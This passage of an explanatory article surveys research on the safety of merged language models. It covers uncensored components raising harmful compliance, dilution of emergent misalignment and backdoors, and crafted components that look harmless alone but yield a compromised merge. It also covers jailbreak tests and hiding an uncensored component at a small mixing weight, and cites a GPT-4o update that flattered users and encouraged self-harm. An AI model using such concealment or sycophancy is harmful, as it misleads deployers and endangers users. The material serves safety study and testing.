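According to the European Commission, the exemption is based partly on the idea that a model is transparent enough if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This reasoning doesn't work well for undisclosed merges. Rio 3.5's public weights let Nex-AGI run its test, but a user who didn't already suspect a particular source model couldn't have determined the model's origin from them.

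The exemption gives publishers another reason to launder a licence. A model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. A publisher who merged such a model and labelled the result MIT could appear to qualify, despite having no right to grant those terms.

Hobbyists may fall outside these rules, because the AI Act counts a model as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Their main obligations come from the components' licences. Apache-2.0, for example, requires notices however little computation a merge takes. A business buyer can also write the provenance record into the contract and have the seller promise that the list of components is complete. Omitting a component would then be a breach of contract, even if the AI Act required no list.

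## Does knowing the parts show whether the merge is safe?

A provenance record shows what went into a model, but only tests can show how the model behaves. Tanveer (2026) writes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that "attribution is not a certificate of benign behavior." If IplanRIO's first model card had listed Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen with the right mixing weights, anyone could have rebuilt Rio 3.5 and confirmed its origin, but they still wouldn't have known whether it refused dangerous requests.

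Testing each component separately doesn't show whether the merge is safe, because averaging two models' weights doesn't average their behaviour. The two small networks in the first section both computed x, but averaging their weights produced a network that output zero for every input. Real merges rarely fail so completely, but they can lose some behaviours and keep others.

### Components that no longer refuse

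*Model merging and safety alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merge methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise. People also deliberately merge models that lack safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, counted 744 uncensored models made by merging one or more uncensored models with others. The merged models tended to fall between their parents in how uncensored they were.

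Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how this depends on the mixing weight. They merged each of three safety-trained models separately with a mathematics fine-tune and with an uncensored version of the same model, using four merge methods and five mixing weights, for a total of 120 merges. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. The table shows how often the models complied when the researchers added the uncensored version by task arithmetic.

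| Uncensored model's mixing weight | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 26.8% | 18.2% | 50.7% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 24.7% | 57.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.0% | 30.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 62.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% |

A mixing weight of 0.2 produced about a fifth of the full increase in Qwen and hardly any in Llama. If a launderer hid an uncensored model at a very small mixing weight, the merge would probably still refuse most of what the original refused. However, the experiment didn't include mixing weights below 0.2.

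The choice of merge method changed the results by at most 3.5 percentage points. However, each merge seems to have added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting changes to resolve. The method could matter more when people merge several fine-tunes.

The mathematics fine-tune had a less predictable effect. It lowered harmful compliance in Qwen and Llama, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that drop to how the judges scored requests involving copyright. Merging it into Mistral raised compliance from 48.3% to 65.2%, as much as the uncensored version did. A record listing "Mistral-7B and a mathematics fine-tune" would look harmless despite this increase.

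*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that some lost safeguards don't matter much. In its merges of instruction-tuned models with their own base models, increasing the base's share lowered scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, towards the base's level, but scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat. The paper calls the base model a "Safety Floor", reasoning that the merge poses no new danger to the public because anyone can already download the base.

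That is a reasonable argument about what a malicious user could obtain, but it doesn't help a company that expects the merge to keep the instruction-tuned model's refusals. It also doesn't cover merges with other fine-tunes, which may be less safe than the base model.

### When merging dilutes a harmful behaviour

Merging can also make a bad component safer. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed averaging a backdoored model with several other models to weaken the backdoor, even if some of those had different backdoors. Later work shows that the effect depends heavily on the other components.

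Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied models with emergent misalignment, which have learned one narrow kind of bad advice but also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either a benign adapter or one trained on risky financial advice. Training on risky financial advice causes the same broad misalignment. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after each merge.

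| Bad-medical adapter's share | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |

100% means the bad-medical adapter's own rate of misaligned answers when its partner is benign, and the weighted average of the two adapters' rates when its partner is misaligned.

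When the components were merged in equal shares, the same harmful adapter left almost no broad misalignment in one merge and almost all of it in the other. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only if the other components share the audited behaviour. A provenance record can name those components, but someone still has to find out how they behave.

Dilution can also reduce broad misalignment faster than the narrow harm an adapter introduces, such as bad medical advice. When the bad-medical adapter had a share of 0.6 in Qwen, the merge kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. A tester who asked only general questions might therefore approve a model that still gave dangerous answers to patients. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow harm persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in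 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened.

The merge method clearly affected how much of the harmful behavior survived. In a smaller run with the harmful adapter at 0.8, a plain weighted average kept 55% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow harm, while TIES kept 26% and 50%.

The size of the partner's changes matters too. Zhou and Rodolà usually rescaled the benign adapter to match the harmful one. When they left a strongly aligned retrieval adapter unscaled, a 10% share of it was enough to remove both kinds of harm. The mixing weights alone are therefore not enough to determine how much each component influences the merge. All of these experiments used adapters, so they don't establish what happens when people merge whole models.

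Merging with a benign model may reduce broad misalignment more than it restores lost refusals. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a merge with a 0.6 share of the uncensored model still produced 65% of the full increase in Qwen's harmful compliance. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, merge partners and measures, but it is a reason not to rely on a benign majority to fix an unsafe component.

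### When good components make a worse model

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of the small model Gemma-3-1B, each with a safety skill. One rated the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale with 77% accuracy. The other refused 88% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

When the two models were merged at equal weights with four methods, the merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, but their accuracy at rating harm was at most 12.9%, when guessing would give about 25%. A hospital that wanted to sort prompts by risk could have picked the right component, recorded it accurately and still ended up with a model that couldn't sort them.

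The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they weren't pulling the weights in opposite directions. But the refusal fine-tune had changed each layer four to five times as much as the other fine-tune, after training on about 29 times as many examples. Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in size caused the collapse. But when they retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the other, three of the four merging methods still gave 10.5% accuracy or less. The fourth, a combination of DARE and TIES, reached 20% accuracy, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The difference in size is probably not the whole explanation, and the study covers only one small base model.

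*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviours that none of their components had. However, ordinary merging doesn't seem to create new abilities easily. Zhou and Rodolà also studied models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. One trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one of the tasks did so at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. An accidental merge may therefore be more likely to lose a safeguard than to gain a dangerous skill.

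Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Purity to Peril* that somebody can deliberately prepare components that look harmless when checked alone but produce a compromised merge.

### Testing the merge itself

A complete and accurate provenance record does not show that a merge is safe. Whoever deploys the merge has to test the merged model, preferably the exact file they will run, because quantization can change its behaviour again.

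A simple refusal test isn't enough either. Ma and colleagues tested models with fixed harmful requests and with an attack that tries several publicly known ways of getting around a refusal. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful answers for three original models and their merges with a mathematics fine-tune.

| Original model | Merge, fixed requests | Original, attack | Merge, attack |
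|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 60% |

The Gemma merge looked safest on the fixed requests but gave harmful answers to most requests when attacked. The original Gemma was just as easy to attack, so the merge didn't cause this weakness. The attack tests used only 50 requests, so small differences in their results mean little.

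Screening the components' weights before merging would take less work, but Ma and colleagues found that this works only in some cases. Their screen measures how much of a component's task vector lies in the directions in which one known method of removing refusals changes the weights. An uncensored model made with that method scored 99%, while mathematics and code fine-tunes scored about 0.1%. But another uncensored model, whose makers removed its refusals through training, also scored 0.1%, even though it complied with 63% of harmful requests on its own.

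A developer can sometimes repair a merge that fails the tests. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only the degraded layers of a fine-tuned model with the corresponding layers of a safe one. When Ma and colleagues tried a version of this on Qwen2.5-7B merged with an uncensored model, compliance with the fixed requests fell from 46% to 16.5% and mathematics scores held up. But under the attack, the repaired model still gave harmful answers 74% of the time, about the same as the original Qwen, because the repair undid the damage from the merge but couldn't remove the weakness Qwen already had.

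### What the record is still good for

Song and Zheng point out that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input. A record helps testers choose which inputs to try. If it lists an uncensored component, they should first test whether the merge refuses harmful requests. Of six public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Ma and colleagues tested, five complied with 42–68% of harmful requests. The sixth complied with 21%, hardly more than the original, while a later release by the same author complied with 68%. A record that gives the model's name but not its exact revision could point testers to the wrong result.

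A record also shows which warnings to follow up. The original Gemma's weakness under attack carried over to its mathematics merge, so a published warning about Gemma would have been useful to people running the merged model. Good safety results carry over less reliably. Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 16% of requests under attack before it was merged with an uncensored model, and to 72% afterwards.

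Records are most useful in a recall. Take the earlier medical fine-tune that gave dangerous dosing advice for children, and suppose other people had already used it in a series of weighted averages, all with the same base model. The names and numbers here are invented:

| Model | Recorded recipe | Share of the faulty fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic-chat | 0.6 medical fine-tune, 0.4 chat model | 0.60 |
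| Clinic-law | 0.5 Clinic-chat, 0.5 legal model | 0.30 |
| Clinic-law, 4-bit | Quantized copy of Clinic-law | About 0.30 |
| Office-helper | 0.2 Clinic-law, 0.8 coding model | 0.06 |

The shares multiply along the chain, so Clinic-law contains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the faulty fine-tune's change. Only Clinic-chat lists the medical model directly, but software that follows the records can find the other three. Their users then know to ask the models about children's doses specifically, since a general safety test could miss a narrow fault. They should test Office-helper too, because a small share doesn't guarantee a small effect, and the coding model might have the same fault.

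Clinic-chat's publisher can rerun the recipe with a corrected medical model, and the others can then rebuild their models from the new version. This should take little computing time, but everyone has to test the new files because the old results no longer apply.

If Clinic-chat's publisher had left the medical model out of its record, the search would have found none of the four. But even with perfect records, the medical model's publisher can't take the faulty models out of use. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI could switch back to an earlier version because it controlled the service. It can't do this with copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million monthly downloads when they wrote. Similarly, people with a copy of Clinic-law would have to check its record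 themselves to learn that the warning applies to them, and then switch the model off.
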